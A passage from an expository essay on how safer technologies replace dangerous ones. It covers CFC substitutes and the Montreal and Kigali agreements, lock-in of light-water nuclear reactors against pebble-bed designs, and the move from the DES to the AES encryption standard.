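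A rise after 1987 would prove little by itself, because chemists may have been patenting more of everything. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with similar chemicals that had nothing to do with ozone. She chose these from the hazardous air pollutants, an American legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. They have many industrial uses, often similar to those of the substitutes. Her main control group is the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the trend closest to that of the substitutes before the treaty. She excluded three pollutants because companies had proposed them as CFC substitutes. She also ended the comparison at 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles, in case new rules on air pollutants affected later research.

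The first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (controls after − controls before).

If patents per substitute rose from 5 to 30 a year while patents per control chemical rose from 5 to 9, the estimated effect would be 25 − 4 = 21. The method assumes that the two groups would have kept moving in parallel without the treaty. Dugoua's actual estimate for patents is also about 21 extra a year for each molecule, an increase of almost 400 per cent on the pre-1987 average of 5.4. For articles the increase is 576 per cent, which she rounds down to 500 in her summary.

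She acknowledges that the first method, which produced these figures, counts some patents several times, because about 40 per cent of them mention more than one molecule. Her second method treats all 14 molecules as a single unit and counts each document once. It compares this unit with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. The resulting estimates are much smaller but still large.

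| Method | Extra patents a year | Increase in patents | Extra articles a year | Increase in articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 21 per molecule | almost 400% | 13 per molecule | 576% |
| Synthetic control | 84 for all 14 together | 135% | 49 for all 14 together | 177% |

Dugoua tested whether chance could explain the second result by repeating the calculation for each pollutant in the comparison pool as if the treaty had applied to it. From 1989 on, the gap for CFC substitutes was larger than nearly all of theirs.

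The lower figures are probably safer to quote. A 1983 study estimated that holding CFC production at 1980 levels would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. With price rises of that size, a 135 per cent increase in patents works out to between 0.14 and 0.27 per cent more patents for each 1 per cent increase in price. Economists have found roughly similar responses to rising energy prices.

A patent count measures progress imperfectly because a trivial patent counts as much as an important one. Dugoua's results hold, though, when she gives more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often. Her count also leaves out recycling and other ways of avoiding CFCs that involve none of the 14 molecules.

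### Hidden inventions and worried consumers

The timing of the increase suggests that it came from new research, not from substitutes that companies had invented around 1980 and kept secret until the treaty created a market. Companies with finished inventions would have hurried to file before their competitors did, and patents would have jumped within months of September 1987. Dugoua found no such jump in the monthly counts. Applications climbed gradually, and the effect became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, about when one would expect new research to produce results.

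Of the 566 companies that took out patents on substitutes after the treaty, 87 per cent had never done so before, although the experienced minority filed more than half of the patents. In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied, another large chemical company, filed patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. But most of their patents came from 1989 onwards.

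Public opinion is harder to rule out. Pictures of the ozone hole had become famous, and in March 1988 scientists established that CFCs had caused it. To see whether consumers drove the research, Dugoua used EPA records of 1,001 requests to use a specific substance for a specific purpose. She found that six of the 14 molecules had uses that consumers never see, such as large industrial chillers. Patents rose sharply for almost all six. They rose more for molecules in consumer products, but the difference disappeared once she accounted for the kinds of work the patents described.

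So shoppers were probably not the main cause. The scientific news could still have mattered, because after March 1988 any chemical company could guess that stricter limits than the treaty required were coming. The patent counts don't show whether companies were responding to the limit that governments had signed or to the stricter ones they expected. Either way, they were responding to limits, as they had in the late 1970s.

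### Was the treaty simply cheap?

Many people have argued the opposite, that the substitutes came first and made the treaty possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that the treaty was largely in the interest of American manufacturers, who had already started moving to safe alternatives. Dugoua also cites the economist Geoffrey Heal for this view, and the New York Times wrote in 2002 that the treaty had succeeded largely because substitutes were readily available.

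The economist Scott Barrett gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Imagine ten countries, where each tonne of pollution avoided is worth 1 to every country, or 10 in total. A country acting alone will make cuts that cost it less than 1 per tonne. It won't make cuts that cost 4, even though the world would gain a net 6 per tonne. A treaty could require those cuts, but any member that dropped out would save 4 per tonne and lose only 1. Barrett concluded that large treaties hold together only when cuts are cheap, which is also when countries would make most of them anyway. He treated the Montreal Protocol as an example. The EPA's 1987 analysis fits his theory, since it found that the benefits to the United States, mostly from avoided cancers, far exceeded the cost to industry.

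Dugoua replies that governments and companies in 1987 expected costs to be low because they expected research to succeed, though costs were not yet low. Chemists had known the most promising molecules for decades, and inventors had patented some of them in the 1930s. But for most of them, nobody yet knew how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether long-term exposure was toxic, or how to adapt existing equipment. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, for instance, rose from about one a year before the treaty to about thirty a year in the three years after it. Lubricant patents, rare among the earlier filings, became common.

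She also argues that the modest first cut made the later ones possible. In the example above, suppose that making the cheap cuts lowers the cost of the expensive ones from 4 to 1.2. A country that drops out then saves a net 0.2 per tonne instead of 3, so a mild trade sanction is enough to keep it in. On this account, the real achievement came in London and Copenhagen, when governments agreed to a phase-out they had been unable to negotiate in 1987.

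Dugoua's evidence that the substitutes were not ready is persuasive, but her evidence about the treaty's effect is less conclusive. Her estimates combine the effects of the treaty, its amendments and the national laws that implemented them, and compare these combined effects with a world of limited unilateral action. If the United States would have restricted CFCs on its own, as Barrett's theory suggests, American law might have prompted much of the same research. Whether the treaty or national law prompted the research matters a great deal to diplomats, but less for displacement, because a national law is also a binding limit.

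But Barrett's argument suggests that the view holds only in some cases. Governments chose a target that industry thought it could meet, and industry thought so because chemists knew roughly where to look for a substitute. They needed a molecule like a CFC with hydrogen in place of some of the chlorine. The companies that stood to lose CFC sales were also among the best placed to sell the replacement, and those with the most patents on CFCs tended to file the most patents on substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. A company whose only product had no known substitute would have fought a limit much harder and might have won.

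Limits may also be too weak when the dangerous technology has a long head start. Liscow, a legal scholar, argues that pollution taxes need to be combined with large government support for clean research, because inventors otherwise keep improving the polluting technology they already know. In the CFC case, however, Dugoua knows of no grants or subsidies specifically for research on substitutes, and almost all of the patents came from private companies. But a replacement for R-12 was a related chemical that could do the same job in a fairly similar machine, while replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding much of an energy system.

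### From HCFCs to flammable refrigerants

Two families of molecules replaced most of the CFCs in cooling: hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in R-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. HCFCs still carry some chlorine to the stratosphere, so governments used them as a stopgap and then began phasing them out too. HFCs contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, which makes them a common example of regrettable substitution.

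By 2016 the world's consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol, attributes this mainly to the need to replace CFCs and HCFCs, along with the growing number of cooling appliances. Limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer had therefore enlarged the market for chemicals that warm the climate. In October 2016 the Protocol's members met in Kigali and agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047. The Secretariat cites projections that the schedule will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

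The Kigali Amendment is a weaker case of a limit coming before its substitute, because replacements already existed for many uses of HFCs. That is one reason the negotiators thought the Protocol's method would work again. They gave ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia extra time because some of the alternatives work poorly at high temperatures.

Many of these alternatives can burn. Replacing chlorine or fluorine with hydrogen generally makes a molecule break down sooner in the air, which is good for the climate, but also makes it easier to ignite. HFC-32 and several newer blends are in safety class A2L, meaning they are only mildly flammable. Propane and isobutane are much more flammable, yet isobutane, a minor choice for home refrigerators in the 1930s, is now the leading climate-friendly one. Carbon dioxide systems, too bulky for the kitchens of the 1920s, have become more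 common in supermarkets in Europe and Japan, where regulation has encouraged them and contractors have learned to install them. In a draft of the same note, the Ozone Secretariat lists safety among the main factors in how fast the change can go, since countries must first update building codes and train technicians. Users of the new refrigerants are again accepting some of the risk that R-12 had removed, in exchange for less harm to everyone else.

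By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include the United States, China and India (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, *10 Years After Kigali*, 2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. In developing countries the fall began before their first limits took effect in 2024. By 2024 the European Union had cut its consumption to 72 per cent below its baseline, well ahead of schedule.

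However, a limit has little effect on a company that can exceed it unnoticed, and enforcement has a gap. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 do not match the quantities that countries report. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the members discussed the discrepancy again in Kigali in November 2026 and asked for more scientific analysis.

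The United States has meanwhile loosened some of its own rules. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), announced in May, allows new supermarket systems from 2027 until 2032 to use refrigerants with a global warming potential of up to 1,400, meaning up to 1,400 times the warming effect of the same weight of carbon dioxide. The earlier rule would have set the ceiling at 150 or 300. The agency expects the changes to save $976 million by 2050, most of it for supermarkets. The environmental group NRDC challenged the rule in court in July in its *Petition for Review* (2026).

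Equipment makers and distributors objected too. Their trade associations, quoted in Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*, pointed out that the total permitted supply of HFCs is still shrinking, so extra demand from supermarkets will raise prices for everyone. The distributors' association put the added refrigerant costs at nearly $8 billion, though both this figure and the EPA's come from parties to the dispute. The manufacturers' objection is remarkable because American industry had blocked a freeze on CFCs in 1980. But manufacturers had since redesigned their products and retooled their factories, and more than 90 per cent of new home and light commercial equipment already used the new refrigerants, so a weaker limit threatened their investment.

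## The view that an early lead decides: nuclear reactors

Once manufacturers had retooled for the new refrigerants, they had their own reasons to keep them. Many economists think something similar happens with most successful technologies, including dangerous ones. Each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, because its makers learn from experience, suppliers set up to serve it, and engineers and regulators get used to it. Economists call this increasing returns. In the rule of choice, the penalty for switching to something safer (*V* + *C*) therefore grows with every user the dangerous technology gains.

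On this view, a safer technology can lose to lock-in only because it arrived late, so the best time to help it is early, before its rival has many users. The view would be weaker if the latecomers had fair trials and lost on their merits.

Nuclear power is a standard example. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water to distinguish it from heavy water. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines, although other designs may have been better for power stations.

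### Coolant, moderator and power density

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases heat and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Slow neutrons do this much more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down. A *coolant* carries the heat out of the core to make steam. Reactor designs differ mainly in which moderator and coolant they use.

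| Design | Moderator | Coolant |
|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water |
| Heavy water | Water with a heavier form of hydrogen | Usually heavy water |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium |
| Sodium-graphite | Graphite | Liquid sodium |
| Fast breeder | None | Usually liquid sodium |

Light-water reactors come in two main types. A pressurised water reactor keeps the water under enough pressure to stay liquid, while a boiling water reactor lets it turn to steam in the core.

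Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and falls to about 1 per cent within several hours. If the cooling fails, the decay heat can melt the core. How fast the core heats up depends largely on its *power density*, the amount of heat it produces per cubic metre.

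According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, China's HTR-PM reactor has a power density of about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth of that of a commercial pressurised water reactor. If both cores lose their coolant and produce decay heat at 1 per cent of full power, each cubic metre gives off about 1 megawatt in the pressurised water reactor and 0.032 megawatts in the HTR-PM. If no heat escapes and it takes 2 megajoules to warm a cubic metre by one degree (a round figure for both), the pressurised water reactor's core warms by about 30 °C a minute and the HTR-PM's by about 1 °C. In reality some heat always escapes, and the HTR-PM's core warms slowly enough for the heat to leak out through the walls. The pressurised water reactor's core warms so quickly that somebody has to get water into it.

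Heating this slowly requires a large core, which is expensive. A pressurised water reactor can produce 3,000 megawatts of heat in about 30 cubic metres, but the same output at the HTR-PM's power density takes about 940. Designers must also divide that volume among many small reactors, because heat from the middle of a wide core would take too long to reach the outside. The owner pays for the extra steel, graphite and buildings, while much of the safety benefit goes to people living nearby.

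### How a head start settles a market

The economist Brian Arthur published a simple model of competing technologies in 1989, and Cowan uses it to interpret the history of reactors. Users arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. There are two types of user, R and S, with different tastes. In this example, type R values A at 10 and B at 8, type S the reverse, and each past adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of past adoptions, the values are:

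| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

An S-type chooses A if 8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, which means *a* − *b* > 20. So once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, both types choose it and its lead can only grow. The same is true of B.

If the two types of user arrive at random and are equally common, the lead drifts back and forth until it eventually passes 20 in one direction. With no head start, each technology has an even chance of winning. If A starts 10 adoptions ahead, its chance is about 74 per cent. If A starts 30 ahead, it is already past the threshold and certain to win.

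A government could pay people to choose B. If A leads by 30 and no one has adopted B yet, an S-type values A at 11 and B at 10 and would need a subsidy above 1. An R-type values them at 13 and 8 and would need more than 5. Subsidising only the S-types keeps B in use but doesn't end the lock-in, because every R-type who chooses A restores the lead that an S-type has just reduced. To bring the lead down to zero and give B an even chance, the government must pay R-types too. If the types arrive alternately, starting with an R-type, eliminating a lead of 30 costs about 56.5 in total. Eliminating a lead of 60 costs about 193, more than three times as much for twice the lead, which is the main argument for acting early.

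So far neither technology is better overall. Now suppose each adoption of B would add 0.15 instead of 0.1. After 100 adoptions of A alone, A is worth 20 to an R-type and 18 to an S-type. If those 100 users had all chosen B, it would be worth 23 and 25, so everybody would be better off. But the next user compares A with an undeveloped B, worth only 8 or 10, and chooses A. B is what Cowan calls "superior", the technology that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one to survive.

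### From submarines to power stations

After the Second World War, the US Navy wanted submarines that could stay submerged for longer than diesel engines allowed. It tried recycling the exhaust with stored oxygen, drawing in air through a snorkel, and nuclear power. Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear programme, commissioned studies of several reactors but, as Cowan notes, chose light water before the other studies were finished. A submarine has little room, so the light-water reactor's high power density was an advantage, although it also makes the core heat up quickly.

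Liquid sodium was the main rival to pressurised water for naval reactors. John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that the sodium reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* had better characteristics than a pressurised water reactor but was less reliable. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, which ended the American monopoly and made the US government eager to show that it also led in peaceful uses of the atom. A light-water reactor was the quickest way to do this. Rickover had been developing one for an aircraft carrier. When that project was in doubt, he proposed building a power station instead, which would still yield useful information for a future carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of nuclear research, wanted to do more research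 first but lost the argument. The plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in 1957.

Commercial orders followed in the 1960s. In 1963 General Electric offered the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey on a *turnkey* contract, under which the manufacturer fixes the price in advance and bears any overrun. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the cost the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The two manufacturers lost a great deal of money on the 14 turnkey plants, according to *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history of American nuclear power for the US Department of Energy (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). In Arthur's model, these losses were a subsidy to the technology that already had the lead.

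The turnkey offers worked quickly. In the year and a half after they ended, utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants were running, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity. They were responding mostly to how they expected light-water reactors to develop. Cowan notes that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, but the average reactor ordered that year was supposed to produce 926.

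Other designs reached the market late. Sweden finished a small heavy-water reactor in 1964, and France and Britain started up prototypes of 70 and 92 megawatts in 1967. A high-temperature gas-cooled demonstration plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, also dates from 1967. By then American utilities were ordering dozens of light-water plants.

Western Europe had an established alternative, though. Britain and France had started with gas-graphite reactors, which can also make plutonium for weapons, and Lindberg thinks these seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. They lost despite a lead in working power stations, which counts against the simplest version of the early-lead view. Cowan argues that events in America and Europe reinforced each other. American subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types that had been tested in the United States. European buyers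 took the rush of American orders as a sign of a breakthrough, while Europeans' willingness to give up their own design reassured American utilities. If Cowan is right, the lead that mattered was the one people expected light water to have, and subsidies and salesmanship could influence that expectation.

### Was light water the worse design?

Lock-in did harm only if one of the losing designs was better. Cowan's evidence on this includes load factors. A plant's load factor is the electricity it produces divided by what it would produce running at full power all the time. This matters a lot because most of a nuclear plant's costs are fixed, and a plant running at 80 per cent spreads them over a third more electricity than the same plant running at 60 per cent.

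Cowan averaged reactors' performance up to 1987 and found that heavy water did better than light water. Heavy water still leads if each country counts once instead of each reactor, but by less, largely because Belgium and Sweden ran their light-water plants extremely well. The averages do not adjust for differences in regulation. A large share of the heavy-water reactors also belonged to one Canadian utility, Ontario Hydro, so some of their advantage may have come from good management. Cowan's cost comparison also relies on Ontario Hydro's figures for its Candu reactors, and the result depends on whether one assumes the world's average load factor or a higher one under Ontario Hydro's management.

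Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors started poorly, but by Cowan's account they had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. By then it was too late for them to attract many buyers.

These figures became available decades after the decision. In 1954 Theodore Stern, an engineer, summarised American studies of what electricity from several kinds of reactor would cost:

| Design | Estimated cost (cents per kilowatt-hour) |
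|---|---|
| Boiling water | 0.64 |
| Fast breeder | 0.65 |
| Pressurised water | 0.68 |
| Sodium-graphite | 1.03 |

Light water looked good, but Stern warned that even the gap between 0.64 and 1.03 might be within the margin of error. So choosing light water was reasonable at the time, but it would have been just as reasonable to keep developing several designs until more was known.

### The rivals' trials

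The AEC did keep several going for a while. It had more than twenty experimental reactors built by 1970, and from 1955 it helped utilities build demonstration plants of different designs. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the alternatives failed in the United States mainly because light water proved the most economical and reliable in these trials. That is the most direct reply to Cowan. The main alternatives among the demonstration plants fared as follows:

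| Plant | Design | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam | Sodium-graphite | Equipment failures and delays; the AEC gave up on the design in 1964 |
| Piqua | Organic liquid as coolant and moderator | Took two years after completion to achieve a chain reaction; the AEC ended support in 1963 |
| Fermi 1 | Fast breeder | Began operating in 1963; core meltdown in 1966 |
| Carolinas-Virginia | Heavy water | Delays and operating problems |
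| Peach Bottom | High-temperature gas-cooled | Finished in 1967, four years after the Oyster Creek order |

A light-water plant also failed. Pathfinder, a boiling water reactor with an extra stage to superheat the steam, never entered commercial operation. But light water had other plants, while most of its rivals had only one.

Cowan had studied this kind of problem in a doctoral dissertation, using a model called the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and wants to win as much as possible over time. If the best machine pays badly on the first few tries, a sensible gambler may abandon it and never learn that it was the best. A reactor design that fails in its only demonstration is in a similar position. Hallam followed a successful experiment but departed from its design in important ways. The AEC signed the Fermi contract after an experimental breeder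 had suffered a meltdown, even though the AEC's own safety advisers wanted more research first. Failures like these partly reflect the designs, but they also reflect how little development the designs had received.

I think the trials weaken Cowan's argument without refuting it. The AEC did try the alternatives, so the Navy's choice did not decide the outcome by itself. But Rickover's programme had already spent years solving light water's problems, so the trials don't show that light water would have won after equal development.

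Another objection is that light water's costs rose, when they should have fallen as companies gained experience. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the average real cost of building American reactors rose 14 per cent a year between those started in the mid-1960s and those started in the mid-1970s. There may still have been increasing returns. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that finishing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and finishing the second by another 4 per cent. Larger and more complicated designs, construction delays and stricter safety rules could have outweighed those savings. Rivals would have faced some of the same pressures. But if learning was this weak, light water's advantage must have come more from expectations, suppliers and familiar regulations than from cheaper construction.

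### Were the alternatives safer?

Cowan's case that light water was inferior rests mainly on cost and reliability, and it's much less clear that the alternatives of the 1950s and 1960s were safer. A graphite-moderated, air-cooled reactor at Windscale in England caught fire in 1957 and spread radioactive material over the countryside. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 combined a graphite moderator with water cooling, so its power could rise as the water boiled away. Sodium coolant burns in air and reacts violently with water. None of these reactors was much like the HTR-PM, but a utility choosing in 1963 could not have bought an HTR-PM, because German engineers had not yet developed the small modular design behind it.

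Even if a clearly safer reactor had been available, American utilities would have had little reason to pay for it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a plant's owner could owe after an accident and made the federal government responsible for damages above the cap. General Electric and Westinghouse had told Congress they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without such protection. Gillespie and colleagues report estimates, in 2010 dollars, that the cap was worth $26 million to $122 million per reactor per year before 1989. Without the cap, an owner who had to buy insurance at that price might have saved a good part of it by choosing a safer design.

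Safer reactors may therefore have failed to appear partly because the harm was external, as with CFCs, and not only because light-water reactors had a head start. The two explanations are hard to separate because the government promoted light-water reactors and limited their owners' liability in the same years.

### China's pebble-bed plant

The HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in eastern China is the first commercial-scale test of a reactor whose safety depends on low power density. Its two reactors share a turbine and together produce about 200 megawatts of electricity. Each reactor contains a large pile of graphite balls, called pebbles, 6 centimetres across. Each pebble holds thousands of uranium particles about a millimetre wide, coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide that trap radioactive material at temperatures up to about 1,620 °C. Helium carries the heat away at up to 750 °C, compared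 with at most 330 °C for the coolant in a light-water reactor.

In August and September 2023, Chinese researchers cut the power supply to each reactor in turn while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat. The helium blowers and water pumps stopped and the operators used no emergency cooling, but both reactors cooled down naturally. The plant began commercial operation that December.

The researchers concluded that the tests had confirmed inherent safety on a commercial scale. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, is more cautious. GRS accepts that the design should rule out a meltdown but considers it wrong to call the whole reactor inherently safe, because other kinds of accident remain possible. If air gets in, it can corrode the graphite and damage the core, although this would probably take two leaks at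 once. The steam side is also at higher pressure than the helium side, so a leak between them could push water into the core, raise its power and force open the safety valves.

Unlike a typical light-water reactor, the HTR-PM also has no pressure-tight containment building. It relies on the coated particles to hold in nearly all the radioactive material, and filters are supposed to catch most of what escapes. GRS adds that there is no agreed way to treat radioactive graphite waste. The two tests succeeded but leave some doubt about meltdowns, because the shutdown rods dropped in during both. They mainly tested whether decay heat could escape, and less whether the reactor could shut itself down without the rods.

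According to the Chinese researchers, electricity from the HTR-PM costs about 20 per cent more than electricity from commercial pressurised water reactors, a gap they expect mass production to close. If Zimmerman's estimates for light water reactors applied, the 12 per cent saving after the first plant would cut the premium to about 6 per cent, and the further 4 per cent saving after the second would cut it to about 1 per cent. This calculation is optimistic given how American construction costs actually developed, and the HTR-PM itself took about eleven years to build.

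China has so far treated the pebble bed as an addition to its light-water programme. GRS counted 45 reactors entering commercial operation there since 2010 and 27 more under construction, and most of the country's reactors are pressurised-water reactors. The follow-up projects that the Chinese researchers describe would supply electricity and high-temperature steam to the petrochemical industry.

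### Four reactors in Texas

On 9 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved construction of four pebble-bed reactors at a chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. The NRC (2026) describes the permit as its first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. X-energy designed the reactor, the Xe-100, and the chemical manufacturer Dow would own the four units. Each would produce 80 megawatts of electricity or 200 megawatts of heat.

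Dow has not yet decided to build it. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and could start the plant early in the 2030s. The plant would also need a separate operating licence.

The plant would replace ageing equipment that supplies Dow's site with power and steam, so it is unlikely to displace a light-water reactor. gHale (2026) reports in *Construction Permit Approved for TX Nuclear Facility* that its main product would be high-temperature steam for industry, with only surplus electricity going to the grid. A light-water reactor runs too cool for some industrial uses, which gives the gas-cooled design an advantage there.

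The Xe-100's safety may also be worth something to the customer. World Nuclear News reports that the reactor should need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional light-water reactor, so a factory could have one next door. The regulator's rules therefore make safety useful to the buyer as well as the neighbours, which makes displacement easier than it was when all reactors had to be built at a distance.

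Lindberg recommends such niches as a way out of lock-in. A newcomer can gain experience where the established technology is weak and later compete with it directly. X-energy hopes to build as many as 144 Xe-100s, which would produce about 11.5 gigawatts. That is much less than the 70 gigawatts of light water reactors that American utilities had ordered before the first full-scale plants were running.

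### Who pays for the revival

The federal government is paying much of the cost of the first plant. nuclear-news' *With federal funding windfall, X-energy advances small nuclear reactor* (2026), a repost of part of a Canary Media article, puts the total federal commitment at up to $2.1 billion after a new award in August. That is about $6.6 million per megawatt of electrical capacity. X-energy has to match the federal money. In early 2023 it estimated the whole project would cost between $4.75 billion and $5.75 billion, and it has not published a new estimate since. Its chief executive told investors he was confident the government would provide more if necessary.

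Some of this money pays for things that light-water reactors have had for a long time. X-energy cannot order its fuel from an established supplier. Its subsidiary is building a factory in Tennessee to make the pebbles, according to the Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026). The NRC also had to review a kind of core it had never approved. Lindberg had warned that rules written around light water would be a formidable barrier to other designs, but the NRC finished this review in 18 months, so that barrier may be getting lower.

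The government is also helping large reactors. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced loans to speed up the construction of ten of them. The loans total $17.5 billion (Walton, 2026, *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors*). These are presumably light-water reactors, like all the large ones now operating in the United States. A loan is worth less to the recipient than a grant of the same size, so the totals are not directly comparable. But in Arthur's model, the outcome depends on how much more help B gets than A, so supporting both may increase the amount of nuclear power without changing which design wins.

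### Giving up instead of switching

In Arthur's model, users must choose A or B, but a country can do without nuclear power. Lindberg lists a crisis in the existing technology as one possible way out of lock-in, then argues that it probably wouldn't work for reactors. Accidents and cost overruns have damaged confidence in nuclear power, but neither governments nor utilities responded by pushing for designs that don't use light water. Lindberg expects that a serious loss of confidence in light-water reactors would end nuclear construction altogether.

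Some countries have already abandoned nuclear power. Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, although none was of the Chernobyl type. An accident with the dangerous design can ruin the market for the safer one, because voters who are afraid of reactors may not distinguish between designs, and coal, gas and renewable energy can all replace the electricity.

Germany ran an experimental pebble-bed reactor at Jülich for more than twenty years and meanwhile built a larger one at Hamm, which closed in 1989 after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power. German engineers also designed a small modular version that was supposed to make a meltdown physically impossible, but nobody in Germany built it. The country shut its last three power reactors, all of them light-water, in April 2023. Less than eight months later, the HTR-PM, which is based on the German modular design, entered commercial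 operation in China.

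## The view that whoever sets the defaults decides: encryption standards and programming languages

According to the fourth view, users of most technologies rarely compare the safety of their options, so what matters is which option they get if they do nothing. When someone opens their bank's website, for example, the browser and the bank's server settle on an encryption method in a fraction of a second. Some methods are more dangerous than others, but the customer never hears about the choice. The view treats deliberate decisions, such as a utility's order for a reactor, which may take years, as the exception.

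The gatekeepers who set the default decide whether a safer technology displaces a more dangerous one. Users never apply the rule of choice by working out whether *h* is greater than *V* + *C*. The gatekeeper makes one decision for everybody, based on what it stands to gain or lose, as Kodak did when it sold home-movie film only on a safety base. Displacement can then be fast and nearly complete even if hardly any users care about the hazard. It can also be delayed for years, however good the safer technology is, because no gatekeeper has acted.

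Encryption suits this view because it has few gatekeepers and good records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards that US federal agencies must follow and many companies copy. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. A handful of browser makers, including Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, decide which methods their browsers accept.

A *cipher* scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A *hash function* condenses a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. A *key exchange* lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to.

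### From DES to AES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US federal cipher in 1977. Its 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017*, a study for NIST by Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), reports that in 1999 a team found the right key in 22 hours with a purpose-built machine and nearly 100,000 networked computers. NIST had anticipated this, and when it renewed DES in 1993, it warned that it would not do so again in 1998.

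In 1999, NIST advised federal agencies to start moving to Triple DES as a stopgap. Triple DES runs DES three times in a row with two or three different keys, which makes the keys much harder to guess but takes about three times as long. Meanwhile, NIST held an open competition for a permanent replacement and received 21 entries from around the world. The winning entry, by two Belgian researchers, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. In a simple laptop test, AES ran about six times as fast as Triple DES, and so about twice as fast as the original DES.

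| Cipher | Standard or official advice from | Key length (bits) | Time to encrypt the same data (DES = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 56 | 1 |
| Triple DES with three keys | 1999 | 168 | About 3 |
| AES | 2001 | 128, 192 or 256 | About 0.5 with a 128-bit key |

AES was therefore both safer and faster than Triple DES, but private companies adopted it slowly. A survey by Leech and colleagues found that they first used AES in their data centres in 2010 on average, and that the last of their data centres followed in 2014. The researchers had expected roughly the quick takeover that would occur if users switched whenever they lost no performance by it, but few of the companies had been eager for anything stronger than Triple DES.

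One reason was the cost of switching. More than three-quarters of the private companies said the change required significant upgrades to hardware or software. Cash machines were especially awkward to upgrade. Even the earlier move from DES to Triple DES cost $700 to $2,000 a machine, usually for a new keypad and new software. The United States had about 200,000 cash machines in 1997, so upgrading that many would have cost $140 million to $400 million.

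The survey evidence on switching costs is mixed, though. Of 41 respondents in banking and finance, 59 per cent said that high switching costs had not been a significant factor. Those who said switching costs had been significant took slightly longer to get from their first use of AES to their last, an average of 5.2 years compared with 4.4 for the others, but the group was small.

On the fourth view, another reason is that nobody switched Triple DES off. NIST could have required every federal user to adopt AES, but it accepted both ciphers because agencies and suppliers had invested so much in the older one. In 2018 it still expected to allow Triple DES until about 2030. NIST also had no legal power over private companies. It could only recommend a default to them, which made it a much weaker gatekeeper than a browser maker.

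It did get people to agree on a single successor. When Leech and colleagues asked what would have happened without AES, 71 per cent of the answers were that different industries or groups would have used different ciphers, and only 19 per cent were that everyone would have settled on another strong one. These guesses are plausible because a cipher is useless unless the other party has it too. The open competition probably helped too, because the National Security Agency had influenced the design of DES and many people suspected a secret back door. AES met little resistance in Europe, partly because the competition was global and the winner was European.

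### How browsers got rid of SHA-1

A website proves its identity with a certificate that a certificate authority has signed. The authority signs a hash of the certificate. This is safe only if nobody can make a second certificate with the same hash, because the signature would be valid for that one too.

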